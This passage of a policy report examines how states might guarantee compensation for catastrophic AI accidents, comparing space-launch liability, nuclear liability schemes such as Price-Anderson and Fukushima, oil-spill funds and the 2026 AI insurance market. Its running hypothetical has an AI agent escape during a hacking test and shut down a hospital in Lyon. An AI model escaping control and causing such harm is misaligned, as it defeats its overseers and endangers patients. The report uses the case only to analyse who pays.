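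The caps are low. Virgin Orbit's 2022 launch licence set a cap of $250 million, and the 2025 licences for Skyrora and Rocket Factory Augsburg set caps of £10.5 million each. According to the government's guidance on *Commercial spaceflight launch liabilities and insurance*, officials model the risk of each launch to decide how much insurance it needs, and generally set the cap at the same figure. The government therefore expects to recover about as much as the insurer will pay.

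A British-style cap on what the state can recover may make little difference for a small rocket company, which may be unable to pay more anyway. Virgin Orbit's only British launch failed in January 2023, and the company filed for bankruptcy that April. A large AI developer has far more money beyond its insurance, so the state would give up much more by capping its claim.

The UK has just changed its limits on satellite operators' liability. The limit for a standard mission was €60 million, according to *Third party liability insurance requirements and limits of operator liability*. For licence applications received after 1 December 2026, the outcome of the UK Space Agency's *Consultation on Orbital Liabilities, Insurance, Charging and Space Sustainability* (2023) sets a default of £50 million. Operators can apply for a lower limit of £20 million or zero. The initial criteria for a lower limit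 are whether operators have completed the agency's cyber and physical security assessments and how they educate themselves about space sustainability.

An AI regulator could copy this by offering a lower cap to developers who pass an outside audit, which would reward safety work before any accident. But educating oneself about sustainability seems a weak test for a discount worth up to £50 million. A developer with a cap of zero would owe nothing toward a treaty claim, so the audit would have to measure something that reduces the risk.

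**France** also caps what the operator pays, and its guarantee covers judgments that victims win in court. Under a 2008 law, each licence sets a ceiling, and a finance act that year set the range at €50 million to €70 million. The operator pays up to the ceiling and the state pays the rest, unless the operator caused the damage intentionally. Occupational Health & Safety's *Commercial Space Launch Indemnification Outdated* (2012), reporting on a US government audit, lists France, China and Russia as countries whose cover had no upper limit.

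**The United States** divides the loss into three layers. The company first buys insurance for the "maximum probable loss", which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) calculates for each operation. For losses to the public, the federal regulation *Financial Responsibility for Licensed and Permitted Activities* (eCFR) defines this as the largest loss with at least a one in ten million chance. The FAA cannot require more than $500 million of insurance, or more than the world market offers at reasonable cost if that is less. The average requirement was about $99 million in 2012.

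The federal government may then pay up to $1.5 billion above the insurance, in 1989 dollars. GAO's *Commercial Space Launches* (2012) put that at about $2.7 billion in 2012, and consumer-price inflation would make it roughly $4 billion today. The company is liable again for anything beyond that.

Under the U.S. Code's *Paying claims exceeding liability insurance and financial responsibility requirements*, the federal government pays only if Congress appropriates the money or passes other legislation. The president has 90 days to propose a compensation plan after a court decision indicates that claims may exceed the insurance. The Senate then has 60 days to consider the plan and can reject it. The government also won't pay for a licensee's wilful misconduct. By 2012, no claim had exceeded a company's insurance, so Congress had never had to decide whether to pay.

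The federal layer was due to expire in September 2025, but Congress extended it in a defence bill. It now covers licences for which the FAA receives a complete application by 30 September 2028. Congress has renewed the programme repeatedly since 1988, usually for a few years at a time. A developer deciding whether to build a ten-year data centre could not safely rely on a guarantee that might lapse after a few years.

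Neither the ceiling nor the expiry date applies to a foreign government's claim under the treaty. If an American rocket did $30 billion of damage in Mexico, the United States would owe Mexico the full amount, even if Congress had let the domestic programme lapse.

### Dividing a $30 billion loss

Suppose a developer's AI system causes $30 billion of harm abroad. The developer has $1 billion of insurance and can pay another $10 billion itself. Private money therefore covers $11 billion, leaving $19 billion unpaid.

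The table compares several ways to divide the loss. The $5 billion cap limits the state's total recovery, including what it gets from the insurer. The American-style row assumes that Congress approves a full $4 billion.

| Arrangement | State pays out | Insurer bears | Developer bears | State finally bears | Victims go without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guarantee | $0 | $1bn | $10bn | $0 | $19bn |
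| Guarantee with full recourse | $30bn | $1bn | $10bn | $19bn | $0 |
| Recourse capped at $5bn | $30bn | $1bn | $4bn | $25bn | $0 |
| Recourse capped at the insurance | $30bn | $1bn | $0 | $29bn | $0 |
| Guarantee of the shortfall only | $19bn | $1bn | $10bn | $19bn | $0 |
| American-style layers | $4bn | $1bn | $10bn | $4bn | $15bn |

If D is the damage, I the insurance, A what the developer can pay and R the cap on recourse, a state that guarantees the whole debt ultimately bears

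D − min(R, I + A)

With a cap of $5 billion, that is $30 billion minus $5 billion, or $25 billion. Raising the cap above $11 billion would bring in no more money, because the developer and its insurer can't pay more than that.

The cap also weakens the developer's incentive to spend on safety. Suppose the developer has a 1% chance of causing this loss, and a $40 million precaution would halve that chance, preventing $150 million of expected harm. With full recourse, the precaution saves the developer 0.5% of $10 billion, or $50 million, in expected costs, so the developer buys it. With the $5 billion cap, the developer has only $4 billion of its own at stake, so it would save only $20 million and doesn't buy the precaution. The state would save $125 million, so it ought to require the precaution by law, which means a government that caps recourse needs a stronger regulator.

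A state guarantee with full recourse divides the loss in the same way as a guarantee that covers only the shortfall. But under a shortfall guarantee, a foreign hospital could spend years collecting from the developer and its insurer before the state paid anything.

The state's guarantee could take effect after a deadline. When an international organisation such as the European Space Agency is liable for damage, the Liability Convention requires the claimant to claim from the organisation first. If the organisation has not paid the agreed or determined sum within six months, the claimant can demand the money from the member states that have joined the treaty. An AI developer could have the same six months to pay, after which the host state would pay whatever was still owed. This seems the best of these arrangements, because a solvent developer would pay its own debts and victims would know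 when they could turn to the state.

A shortfall guarantee fully protects victims only if it covers whatever the developer leaves unpaid, because nobody knows before an accident what a failed AI company's chips and models will sell for. If the developer's assets brought only $6 billion in a forced sale, a fixed guarantee of $19 billion would leave victims $4 billion short, while a guarantee of whatever remained unpaid would require the state to pay $23 billion.

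Recourse can also bring in less than the table shows, because the state may have to share the developer's assets with other creditors. Suppose those assets total $10 billion and the developer also owes lenders $10 billion. After the insurer has paid, the developer owes $29 billion for the accident, out of total debts of $39 billion. If the creditors share in proportion to their debts, the state collects about $7.4 billion and bears $21.6 billion. If the lenders hold security over the developer's chips, the state could collect much less. A government that wants the full $10 billion has to take collateral or obtain priority over the lenders before the accident.

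### Adding a second payer

Suppose an insurer gives the host state a counter-guarantee of $8 billion, payable once the developer has run out of money. The host state's share of the loss falls from $19 billion to $11 billion. If a second state instead promises to reimburse half of the $19 billion, each state bears $9.5 billion. If both promises apply and the insurer pays first, each state bears $5.5 billion. The victims receive the full $30 billion in every case, as long as the host state honors its guarantee.

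The insurer's premium can make the developer more careful. At a 1% risk, the insurer expects to pay $80 million, so it would charge at least that much. If the precaution halves the risk, the premium could fall by $40 million. A developer that pays the premium would save this amount in addition to the $50 million it saves through recourse. This added incentive disappears if the government pays the premium or the insurer cannot tell whether the developer took the precaution.

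American launch insurance works partly as a counter-guarantee. According to the eCFR, the policy must protect the federal government as well as the launch company, its customer and their contractors. The insurer has to pay even if the company is bankrupt or has not paid its premiums, and a breach by one insured party does not cancel the cover for the others. AI insurance would need similar terms. Otherwise, a developer that lied about its safeguards could leave the state without cover when it was most likely to need it.

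A second state's promise to pay doesn't save taxpayers as a group any money. Its main advantage is that it gives another government a reason to check what the developer does on its territory. The guarantor, not the victims, should bear the risk that the second state won't pay. The space treaty follows this principle. Countries that launch something together may agree how to split the cost, but each owes the injured state the full amount. Co-sponsors of seabed mining are also each liable for the full amount.

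### Which country would be the guarantor?

Suppose a developer has its head office in California and runs its model in a privately owned data centre in Iceland. A contractor in London conducts a hacking test for the developer. The agent being tested escapes and shuts down a hospital in Lyon. Customers in Brazil use the same model but have nothing to do with the test.

In space law, a country is a "launching state" if it launches an object, procures the launch, or if the object is launched from its territory or facility. Several countries can qualify at once. In Perry's example, France and Germany build a satellite and launch it from Kazakhstan, so all three are launching states.

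The table applies these tests to the Lyon case, together with three used for companies, ships and nuclear plants.

| Test | AI equivalent | Country in the Lyon case | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launches the object | Runs the model | The US, if the developer's nationality counts | The contractor may also have run it |
| Procures the launch | Orders the run | The US, through the developer | A broad reading would include every customer's country |
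| Territory of the launch | Location of the computers | Iceland | One run can use computers in several countries |
| State's launch facility | Government-owned computers | None | Most computing sites are private |
| Nationality | Head office or place of incorporation | The US | A company can move or set up subsidiaries |
| Flag | Country that registers the model | Whichever the developer chose | Developers could choose the weakest regulator |
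| Site of installation | Fixed computing site | Iceland | The important decisions may happen elsewhere |

Nationality is the best single criterion for this accident, because people in California chose the safeguards and commissioned the test. It would be a worse criterion if the company moved its legal seat to a small country and left its staff where they were. The place where managers make decisions about training and testing would be harder to manipulate than the place of incorporation.

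Registering ships under foreign flags has a poor record. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands register a large share of the world's merchant shipping for owners based elsewhere. A state guarantee for AI would make this kind of registration expensive for a country that intended to honour the guarantee. But a country with little money might sell registrations anyway and then be unable to pay.

Assigning liability by where the computers are located is practical because inspectors can find them, but it could place an enormous debt on a country that did very little. The $19 billion shortfall from the earlier example is about half of Iceland's annual economic output. *Autonomizing Outer Space* (Li, 2025) raises a similar objection about AI-controlled spacecraft, that a country might have to pay merely because it supplied the launch facilities, even though it had no control over what the system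 did. Lulu Makapela adds in *Space Liability* (Bratu, Makapela and colleagues) that such liability is especially hard for developing countries to manage when they join launch partnerships.

A victim is safest when several tests apply, because no company can then escape them by moving one part of its business. It would be fairer to the states if the country where the developer makes its decisions paid first and then recovered an agreed share from the data-centre country. If the United States and Iceland agreed to split the shortfall 90% to 10%, Iceland would bear $1.9 billion. That is still a lot for Iceland, but it would have known its percentage before it let anyone build the data centre.

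What Britain owes depends on what the London contractor did. If its staff chose the safeguards and kept the test going after an alarm, it was running the model as much as the developer was, and Britain should contribute. If it supplied only a monitoring tool, it was more like a company that makes a rocket part, and selling the part does not make that company's country a launching state. Brazil should owe nothing. The case would be different if a customer deliberately directed an attack, but it would still be hard to justify making a government guarantee the conduct of everyone in the country who buys a subscription.

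A state guarantee is hardest to apply when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, because anyone can then copy the model, modify it and run it on their own computers. In space law, a country remains the launching state even after a company sells the satellite to a foreign buyer. Perry notes that countries can therefore require permission for a transfer, and that Denmark can make the buyer promise to reimburse it. A government cannot get that promise from thousands of anonymous people who download a model.

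If the guarantee continued indefinitely after a developer published a model's weights, the original host state would be covering strangers' conduct for as long as copies existed. If it ended on publication, victims would lose it just when whoever ran the model might be impossible to find or too poor to pay. A compromise would be to cover harm that the developer could reasonably have prevented before publication, but not harm that depended on someone else's deliberate modification. The state could require collateral before publication, because afterwards it could do little to control the risk.

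### Are AI systems enough like rockets?

A grant application on Manifund, a site that funds research projects, describes commercial space law as "structurally isomorphic" to the problem of frontier AI. It argues that in both fields private companies put people around the world at risk without clear territorial jurisdiction. Jurisdiction is unclear for satellites in orbit, but much less so for launches, because a rocket normally leaves from a known site, with a licence, and the country responsible can stop it beforehand.

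Launches are also few enough for officials to examine. The Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Space Launch and Reentry Regulations* (2025) reports that the FAA licensed about 676 launches and re-entries from 1989 to 2023. There were 113 in the 2023 fiscal year, the busiest up to then. By contrast, OpenAI reviewed billions of its earlier runs.

This difference matters less if the state licenses developers or families of models instead of individual runs. The FAA already does something similar by letting a single licence cover many flights by the same family of vehicles, from several sites. Both markets are also concentrated, since SpaceX makes about five in six American launches and only a handful of companies train the most capable AI models. A regulator could plausibly attach a guarantee to each developer's licence and require separate approval for the developer's riskiest tests.

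Calculating the required insurance would be harder for AI than for rocket launches. The FAA has decades of launch records, and engineers can model where debris is likely to fall. Nobody can yet estimate how much damage an AI agent has a one in ten million chance of causing. Even a rough estimate might be useless. If a developer has a 1% chance of causing $30 billion of harm, its maximum probable loss is at least $30 billion, so its required insurance would be the $500 million ceiling whatever the exact estimate. Regulators would have to set the amount another way, such as by how much cover insurers will sell.

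AI insurance should also last as long as the developer runs the model, and for some time afterwards, because victims may discover the damage late. Insurance for an orbital launch generally has to last only about 30 days, because most of the risk comes in the first minutes. After that period, another part of the eCFR provides for the federal government to pay eligible claims from the first dollar, up to the usual ceiling. People may use an AI model for years, so with the same insurance period, taxpayers would carry nearly all the risk, including for small accidents that the developer could easily afford.

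The treaty's time limits are more suitable. A government that doesn't know about the damage, or cannot identify the launching state, has a year to claim from when it finds out or reasonably should have. It can increase its claim until a year after the full extent of the damage is known. Under the same rule, Australia would have until September 2027 to claim over the Medicare breach.

Finding the responsible system may be harder than meeting the deadline, as it was for Hugging Face. Space law has a similar weakness with small debris, which may be impossible to trace to a country. In 2000, the legal scholar Mark Sundahl proposed that spacefaring nations share such losses through a form of market-share liability. For AI, that would require a fund, since no single state could be asked to guarantee an unknown developer's debt. A cheaper first step would be to require developers to keep records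 that let an independent investigator match an agent to its owner.

Li worries that if a spacecraft controlled by AI is involved in a collision in orbit, a state might escape liability by arguing that the system acted autonomously and that the state itself breached no standard of care. This defense would not work for damage on Earth, where the claimant needs to prove only that the spacecraft caused the harm. Stefan-Michael Wedenig (2025), in *The Liability of the Launching State Under the Outer Space Treaty*, suggests that highly advanced AI could be a fundamental change of circumstances, a ground on which states can sometimes suspend or end a treaty. An AI guarantee should therefore state explicitly that a system's autonomy neither excuses the guarantor nor lets it withdraw from claims that have already arisen.

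The largest gap is financial harm, because the space treaty was written for falling debris and covers only injuries and damaged property. An AI agent could shut down a payment system for a week without injuring anyone or breaking a machine. Suppose only $5 billion of the $30 billion loss came from injuries and damaged property, and the rest was lost trade. A guarantee that used the treaty's definition of damage would cost the state nothing, because the developer and its insurer could pay the $5 billion themselves. The businesses that lost the other $25 billion could claim at most the $6 billion of private money that remained.

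## What does nuclear liability show about sharing losses between operators and states?

Nuclear law covers some of the lost trade that the space treaty leaves out, and it requires companies to arrange money for victims before an accident. It has also been applied to a catastrophe, the 2011 meltdowns at Fukushima. The plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), has since paid out more than ¥11 trillion (roughly $75 billion). The Japanese state advanced nearly all of that money.

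### The bargain between operators and governments

In the 1950s, companies hesitated to build nuclear reactors because one accident could bankrupt them and insurers would sell only limited cover. Governments offered a bargain that most countries with nuclear power still keep. A plant's operator is liable for all harm to outsiders, even without proof of fault, and must hold insurance or other financial security for a fixed sum. In return, many countries cap what the operator owes and use public money to pay some of the loss above the cap.

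Victims generally cannot sue the firm that designed the reactor or made a faulty valve, because the law *channels* every claim to the operator. The UK government's *Nuclear Third Party Liability for Advanced Nuclear Technologies* (2026) explains that this protects suppliers and investors, while the operator's compulsory cover means that victims have a defendant who can pay. India departed from this model in 2010, when its parliament, with the Bhopal disaster in mind, let operators recover money from suppliers of defective equipment. American and French reactor builders then stayed out of the Indian market for years.

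The treaties also send claims to the courts of the country where the accident happened. The British government says this gives victims clarity, but it also benefits the industry, because a French farmer harmed by a British reactor would have to sue in Britain.

The United States reaches a similar result in a different way. Ordinary state law still decides who is liable, but the operator's cover pays on behalf of whoever is liable. Operators can still defend themselves by arguing that they were careful, unless the accident was an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence". The regulator decided that the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania did not qualify.

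### Who pays in each layer

Most of Western Europe uses the Paris Convention of 1960 and a supplementary convention signed in Brussels in 1963. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Brussels Convention Supplementary to the Paris Convention on Third Party Liability* sets out three layers of compensation. The operator covers at least the first €700 million. The state where the plant stands pays the difference between the operator's amount and €1.2 billion, and all the member governments together add €300 million. Each government's share of the €300 million depends 35% on the size of its economy and 65% on its nuclear capacity. Only victims in countries that joined the Brussels convention, and so agreed to contribute, can receive the public money.

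Some countries go well beyond these minimums. Germany, Switzerland and Japan set no cap on what the operator of a power reactor owes, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Operators’ Third Party Liability Amounts and Financial Security Limits* (2026), and the Netherlands provides public funds of up to €3.2 billion. Britain is making operators responsible for the layer of compensation that the host state would otherwise cover, and their limit will reach €1.2 billion in 2027. Diplomats agreed on the current European amounts in February 2004, but the amounts took effect only in January 2022. If an AI treaty took 18 years to update its limits, they would be out of date for most of that time.

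The Convention on Supplementary Compensation, in force since 2015, is open to countries outside Europe. Its members include the United States, Japan, Canada, India and, since January 2026, Britain. Each member normally ensures that 300 million special drawing rights (SDR) are available for an accident at home. The SDR, the International Monetary Fund's unit of account, is worth about $1.40. If that is not enough, the members contribute to a shared pool, which the Nuclear Energy Agency now puts at SDR 117.9 million.

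Half of this pool is reserved for victims outside the country where the accident happened, a rule that would suit AI well. A government's contribution depends mostly on its nuclear capacity. A 2007 American statute requires the US government to collect its share for accidents abroad from nuclear suppliers, so taxpayers are not meant to bear it.

American nuclear operators mostly insure each other. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the owner of each site buys $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every reactor owner in the country pays a *retrospective premium*, charged only after an accident, of up to about $158 million per reactor. With 95 reactors in the scheme, that can raise about $15 billion, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. A 5% surcharge can add $7.9 million per reactor. The federal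 government guarantees the operators' payments, but if damages exceed them, Congress has promised only to decide whether to provide more.

The table shows how each scheme would apply to a loss of 30 billion in the scheme's own currency, the same figure used for the AI accident in the space-law example.

| Who pays | Paris and Brussels minimum (€) | Supplementary Compensation minimum (SDR) | United States ($) |
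|---|---|---|---|
| Operator or its insurer | 0.70bn | 0.30bn | 0.50bn |
| All reactor owners together | – | – | 15.76bn |
| Host state | 0.50bn | – | – |
| Pool of states | 0.30bn | 0.12bn | 0.06bn |
| Nobody | 28.50bn | 29.58bn | 13.68bn |
| Share of loss covered | 5% | 1% | 54% |

In the middle column, the host state would pay part of the first SDR 300 million if its law set a lower limit for the operator. The American figure for the pool, about $57 million, is the NRC's estimate.

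The American scheme covers far more than the others because it has so many reactors to charge. But the law limits each reactor's premium to about $25 million a year, so collecting the full amount would take more than six years. Even governments that have cooperated on nuclear power for sixty years have agreed to pay very little for accidents in one another's countries, and their shared pools are tiny beside a loss of this size.

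### Three Mile Island and Chernobyl

Three Mile Island was an easy case for the American scheme. Insurers had $140 million available, and the total, including legal costs, came to about $71 million. When the governor advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave, adjusters advanced them money for living expenses. The adjusters asked families to return any unspent money, and several thousand dollars came back. The insurers also reimbursed more than 600 people and families for lost wages and later settled a class action over economic losses. The last litigation ended in 2003.

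By contrast, the Soviet Union, which belonged to no nuclear liability treaty, paid other states nothing after the 1986 explosion at Chernobyl. Fallout reached most of Europe. Governments destroyed crops and restricted grazing, and Britain kept some restrictions on moving sheep until 2012. Several countries compensated their own farmers.

No government brought a formal claim against the Soviet Union over Chernobyl. The grounds for a claim under customary law were uncertain, and several of the injured countries had reactors of their own, so they probably did not want to set a precedent. Five years before the accident, the Soviet Union had paid Canada C$3 million for the debris of one satellite. The much larger sums at stake after Chernobyl may explain some of the difference, but Canada also had a treaty that made the Soviet Union liable.

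### Fukushima

Japanese law set no cap on TEPCO's liability, but it required cover of only ¥120 billion for a plant like Fukushima Daiichi. Because private insurers excluded earthquakes, the cover came from an indemnity contract with the state. TEPCO received ¥188.9 billion under such contracts, according to its *Financial Assistance from the Nuclear Damage Compensation and Decommissioning Facilitation Corporation* (2026). TEPCO's *原子力損害賠償のお支払い状況等* (2026) lists payments of ¥11.693 trillion on some 3.6 million claims by 29 May 2026. The money arranged in advance therefore covered less than 2% of the compensation paid.

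The rest came from a public body the government set up after the accident to keep TEPCO solvent. The state gives this body bonds, which it cashes when TEPCO needs money for victims. TEPCO receives the money as grants and does not record it as a loan. Each year the body pays its profits back to the treasury. 日本時事新聞's *東電の賠償に充てた国の資金、回収は最短2050年度 株価が今のままなら15年延びる 検査院* (2026) describes how Japan's Board of Audit checked the accounts in November. The government has authorised ¥15.4 trillion of bonds and paid out roughly ¥11.5 trillion, of which it has recovered ¥3.58 trillion.

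The audit projects that the treasury will recover the full ¥15.4 trillion by the 2050 fiscal year if everything goes to plan, including the sale of the state's TEPCO shares for ¥4 trillion. At the average share price of the last fiscal year, the shares would fetch about ¥1 trillion. If they sold at that price and TEPCO's extra payments stayed at their present level, recovery would take until 2065.

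TEPCO would contribute about ¥5.1 trillion under the plan, a third of the total. Japan's other nuclear companies together pay about ¥127 billion a year, although they had nothing to do with the accident. This is in effect an insurance premium charged after the accident. Taxpayers cover the interest, which the auditors estimated at about ¥102 billion a year at recent rates but left out of their projections.

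In practice, this recourse depends on the debtor's profits. TEPCO paid no special contribution for 2022, when high fuel prices pushed it into a loss. A government that owns the company's shares and needs its earnings has a financial interest in its success, which is awkward if that government also regulates it. The Japan News' *Tepco's Rebuilding Still Far from Complete* (2026) describes TEPCO as effectively nationalised and reports an official estimate of ¥23.4 trillion for the total cost of the accident, including decontamination and dismantling the reactors.

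Victims of Fukushima have done better than victims of most disasters. After courts awarded evacuees more than the official guidelines provided, a government panel widened the guidelines in December 2022, and TEPCO then paid about ¥348 billion more to some 1.37 million people without their having to sue. It has also paid more than ¥90 billion for losses linked to the release of treated water into the sea, including those from foreign bans on Japanese seafood. Tsunami victims had no company to claim from, and the World Nuclear Association, an industry body, complains in *Liability for Nuclear Damage* that those who lost their homes received less than half as much in total as the nuclear evacuees.

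Evacuees also sued the government, arguing that its regulators should have made TEPCO protect the plant after an official assessment in 2002 warned of large earthquakes offshore. In June 2022 the Supreme Court ruled three to one that the state was not liable. The majority reasoned that the tsunami was much larger than predicted and came from a different direction, so sea walls designed for the predicted tsunami would probably not have kept the water out. The dissenting judge thought that waterproofing the buildings could have prevented the accident.

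The claim therefore failed on causation, and the majority did not decide whether the regulators had been careless. Other courts followed the ruling, and in January 2026 the Supreme Court dismissed nine more appeals, according to *The State of Fukushima's Recovery 15 Years after 3/11*. In August another 176 evacuees dropped their claims against the state when they settled with TEPCO, as The Japan Times' *Evacuees from Fukushima nuclear meltdown reach settlement with Tepco* (2026) reports.

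The Japanese state had no legal duty to compensate the Fukushima victims, but it still financed almost all of their compensation. Letting TEPCO collapse would have left more than a million voters unpaid and endangered Tokyo's electricity supply. If an AI developer harmed people abroad, its host government would face much less of this pressure, so a legal duty to pay would matter more to those victims than it did to Fukushima's.

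### Does a cap subsidise risk?

Critics of Price-Anderson call its cap a hidden subsidy, because the public bears the largest losses and operators do not pay for that protection. The subsidy is hard to estimate. In 1990 the economists Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell put it at about $22 million per reactor per year. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes reworked the calculation in 1998 and got about $2.3 million. In 2008 the Congressional Budget Office estimated it at about $600,000, or less than 1% of the cost of electricity from a new plant.

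A simple calculation shows why the answers differ so much. If p is the yearly chance of an accident at one reactor, H the harm and L the money available under the scheme, the expected loss left with the public is

p × (H − L)

If an accident caused $100 billion in damage and about $16 billion was available to cover it, a one in 100,000 annual chance of such an accident would mean an expected uncovered loss of roughly $840,000 per reactor per year. At a chance of one in 10,000, that rises to $8.4 million. Nobody can tell from experience which probability is right, because the United States has never had an accident of that size.

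Supporters answer that the cap takes little from victims, because without it an operator would go bankrupt long before paying $100 billion. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) makes this argument and concludes that a cap improves matters if it is well above what the operator could pay and comes with compulsory insurance. The argument is right about victims but less reassuring about operators' incentives to prevent accidents. The owner of a single reactor would pay about $166 million in premiums and surcharge whether the accident happened at its own plant or at one across the country. A company worth $20 billion would have far more to lose under ordinary law.

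An operator cannot avoid the loss of its own plant. At Three Mile Island, the cleanup alone cost about $1 billion, and TEPCO's shareholders lost most of their money. These losses give nuclear companies a strong reason to be careful even where the cap on liability is low. Japan had no cap, yet TEPCO left its emergency generators where a tsunami could flood them. One accident cannot show that unlimited liability fails to deter, but it suggests that such liability adds little when managers believe the accident will not happen.

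### Did insurers and rivals make reactors safer?

Retrospective premiums also give every operator a reason to worry about the least safe plant in the country. In Trout's account, this shared exposure helped the industry police itself. A single pool, American Nuclear Insurers, sells all the liability cover, sends engineers to inspect plants and shares its recommendations with the companies it insures. A mutual insurer owned by the utilities, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, covers damage to the plants themselves. It requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which runs its own inspections.

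INPO has power over utilities. When one ignored its warnings about a plant in the 1980s, INPO took the warnings to the company's board and the federal regulator, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. Trout cites studies that judge the institute very effective. American reactors also became much more reliable, going from less than 60% of their potential output around 1980 to about 90% since the early 2000s, with far fewer emergency shutdowns.

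It is hard to say how much of this improvement the insurers caused. Price-Anderson was already 22 years old when the Three Mile Island accident happened, and retrospective premiums had existed for several years. The utilities founded INPO only after the accident frightened them, while the federal regulator was tightening its own rules. Inspections also missed serious damage. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had been eating into the reactor's steel lid for years and had almost gone through it. The evidence suggests that private monitoring worked well alongside a strong regulator, but it does not show that insurance would have worked without one.

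### What carries over to AI

Trout wants AI developers to face strict liability for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. As in nuclear law, the developer alone would be liable, up to a cap, and would have to buy insurance. Trout argues that insurance suits AI especially well because the developers who push ahead fastest are likely to be those who most underestimate the danger, and a premium makes them pay now for a risk they would otherwise ignore. Insurers would have to pool their money to cover losses this large. Since they would then not be competing, Trout expects them to fund safety research, inspect developers and lobby for stricter rules.

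Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, also regard nuclear power as the closest parallel, because in both fields the worst accident could cost more than the whole industry can pay. They also draw on the rule that a nuclear operator remains liable if poor security lets an outsider cause harm. Under a similar rule, a developer would be liable for misuse of its system that adequate safeguards would have prevented. But they warn that a cap on liability limits compensation without reducing the danger.

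The first difficulty in copying nuclear law is location. A reactor stays on one licensed site, so its operator, its host state and the place where an accident began are all clear. The agent in the Lyon example ran in Iceland on instructions from California. If a treaty treated the data centre as the scene of the accident, the French hospital would have to sue in Iceland. If it treated the hospital as the scene, the developer would face courts all over the world, which the nuclear treaties were designed to prevent. Channelling every claim to the developer is also less fair when a customer has given the agent its tools and instructions, because the customer may have been better placed to prevent the harm.

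Nuclear engineers can also put an upper bound on the damage, because the amount of radioactive material at a site limits how much can escape. Britain can therefore sensibly set an €80 million limit for a research reactor and a far higher one for a power station. Nobody has an equivalent measure for AI. Trout suggests that a cap much above $200 billion would reduce how much AI companies do without making them more careful. Yet after almost seventy years of experience, insurers sell American reactor sites only $500 million of liability cover, one four-hundredth of that sum. A law that made developers insure the full $200 billion would require them to buy a policy that no one sells.

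AI insurance is also hard to price. Nuclear insurers began with almost no claims to learn from, but they had engineering models of how pumps and valves fail. Today an average site pays about $1.5 million a year for $500 million of cover. AI insurers lack such models. They will probably see many more small accidents, like those at Medicare and Hugging Face, and could learn quickly which safeguards fail. But frequent small intrusions may be little help in estimating the chance of a catastrophe, and a developer's next model could make last year's claims irrelevant.

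A developer also keeps its most valuable asset after an accident. An agent that shuts down a hospital does not damage the data centre or the model, whereas a nuclear accident can destroy the reactor, which is the loss an operator fears most. A low liability cap would therefore weaken an AI company's incentive to prevent accidents more than a utility's.

Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, gives a reason taxpayers might object more to paying for AI accidents than for nuclear ones. Governments can justify supporting nuclear power or vaccines by their broad public benefit, but the case for underwriting private AI products is less clear because they may not offer such a benefit.

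### Making the users pay

Oil shipping shows that the upper layer of compensation does not have to be public money. A tanker owner is strictly liable for a spill up to a cap that depends on the size of the ship, and must carry insurance. Above the cap, an international fund pays. Its money comes from companies, mainly refineries and power companies, that receive more than 150,000 tonnes of oil a year by sea in member countries. Each contributes in proportion to the oil it receives. Governments report the tonnages but normally contribute nothing.

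The limits were too low for large spills. When the tanker *Prestige* sank off Spain in 2002, the shipowner's insurance and the fund together could pay about €172 million, but Spanish courts later put the damage at well over €1 billion. The following year, states adopted a protocol for a supplementary fund because the existing maximum "might be insufficient" in some countries, according to the preamble printed in the Dutch treaty series, Tractatenblad (2004). Countries that joined can now draw on up to SDR 750 million per spill, including what the shipowner and the first fund pay. Governments do not have to provide this money, which is several times the whole pool under the Convention on Supplementary Compensation.

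For AI, the counterpart of an oil receiver would be a large business that buys access to models. A levy on these purchases would charge those who benefit from AI, including in countries with no developers. It could also raise money from many more companies than the few that train the strongest models. But AI use would be harder to measure than oil, which customs officers can weigh as it comes ashore. A company that downloads an open model and runs it on its own machines makes no purchase that a fund could count.

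## What forms of public backstop have been proposed for AI?

Nuclear power's backstops build on private insurance, but little private insurance is available for AI. In 2026 many large insurers received permission to exclude AI losses from ordinary business policies, while a few specialists sold separate AI cover with low limits. Some proposals would have the state pay for losses above what insurers will cover, while others would have rival developers or investors pay.

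### The insurance market in 2026

In January the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced a clause excluding generative AI from general liability policies. More than 60 insurers have filed to use AI exclusions this year, and state regulators have approved over 80% of such requests, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*. Chubb, Travelers and Berkshire Hathaway are among those filing. AIG also filed, but has no current plans to use its exclusion. W. R. Berkley's wording excludes "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a company could lose its cover just because a plaintiff alleges that AI was involved.

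Insurers use the term "silent cover" for older policies that never mention AI but may still pay for AI losses. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) estimate that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents is of this kind, and that insurers charge no premium for it. The lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance, and PYMNTS reports in *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* that some people in the industry call the warnings overblown and part of a sales campaign. The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey also expect worries about whether AI can be insured to prove exaggerated, because existing policies already pay some AI claims and a separate market is forming, as one did for cyberattacks.

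The market for AI insurance is still small. Since 2018, Munich Re has sold policies that pay when a model performs worse than an agreed standard. Armilla covers up to $25 million per customer, and AIUC covers up to $50 million for companies that pass its own safety certification. AXA XL covers businesses that develop or deploy their own models, but not the far larger number that use someone else's.

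Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, compared 26 insurance products and exclusions with 55 AI threats, using insurers' public statements rather than their contracts. The only problem they found that was really new to insurers was that so many businesses depend on the same few models. Three developers supply over 80% of the models that businesses use. Insurance works by pooling losses that mostly happen independently, but one faulty model could harm thousands of policyholders in the same week.

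Developers can't buy much insurance either. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of cover for AI risks, which would pay for 1% of the $30 billion accident in the earlier examples. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues think private insurers could eventually cover catastrophes costing in the low tens of billions of dollars, though with some strain. Above that, they expect most of the money to come from governments.

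### A fee for every training run

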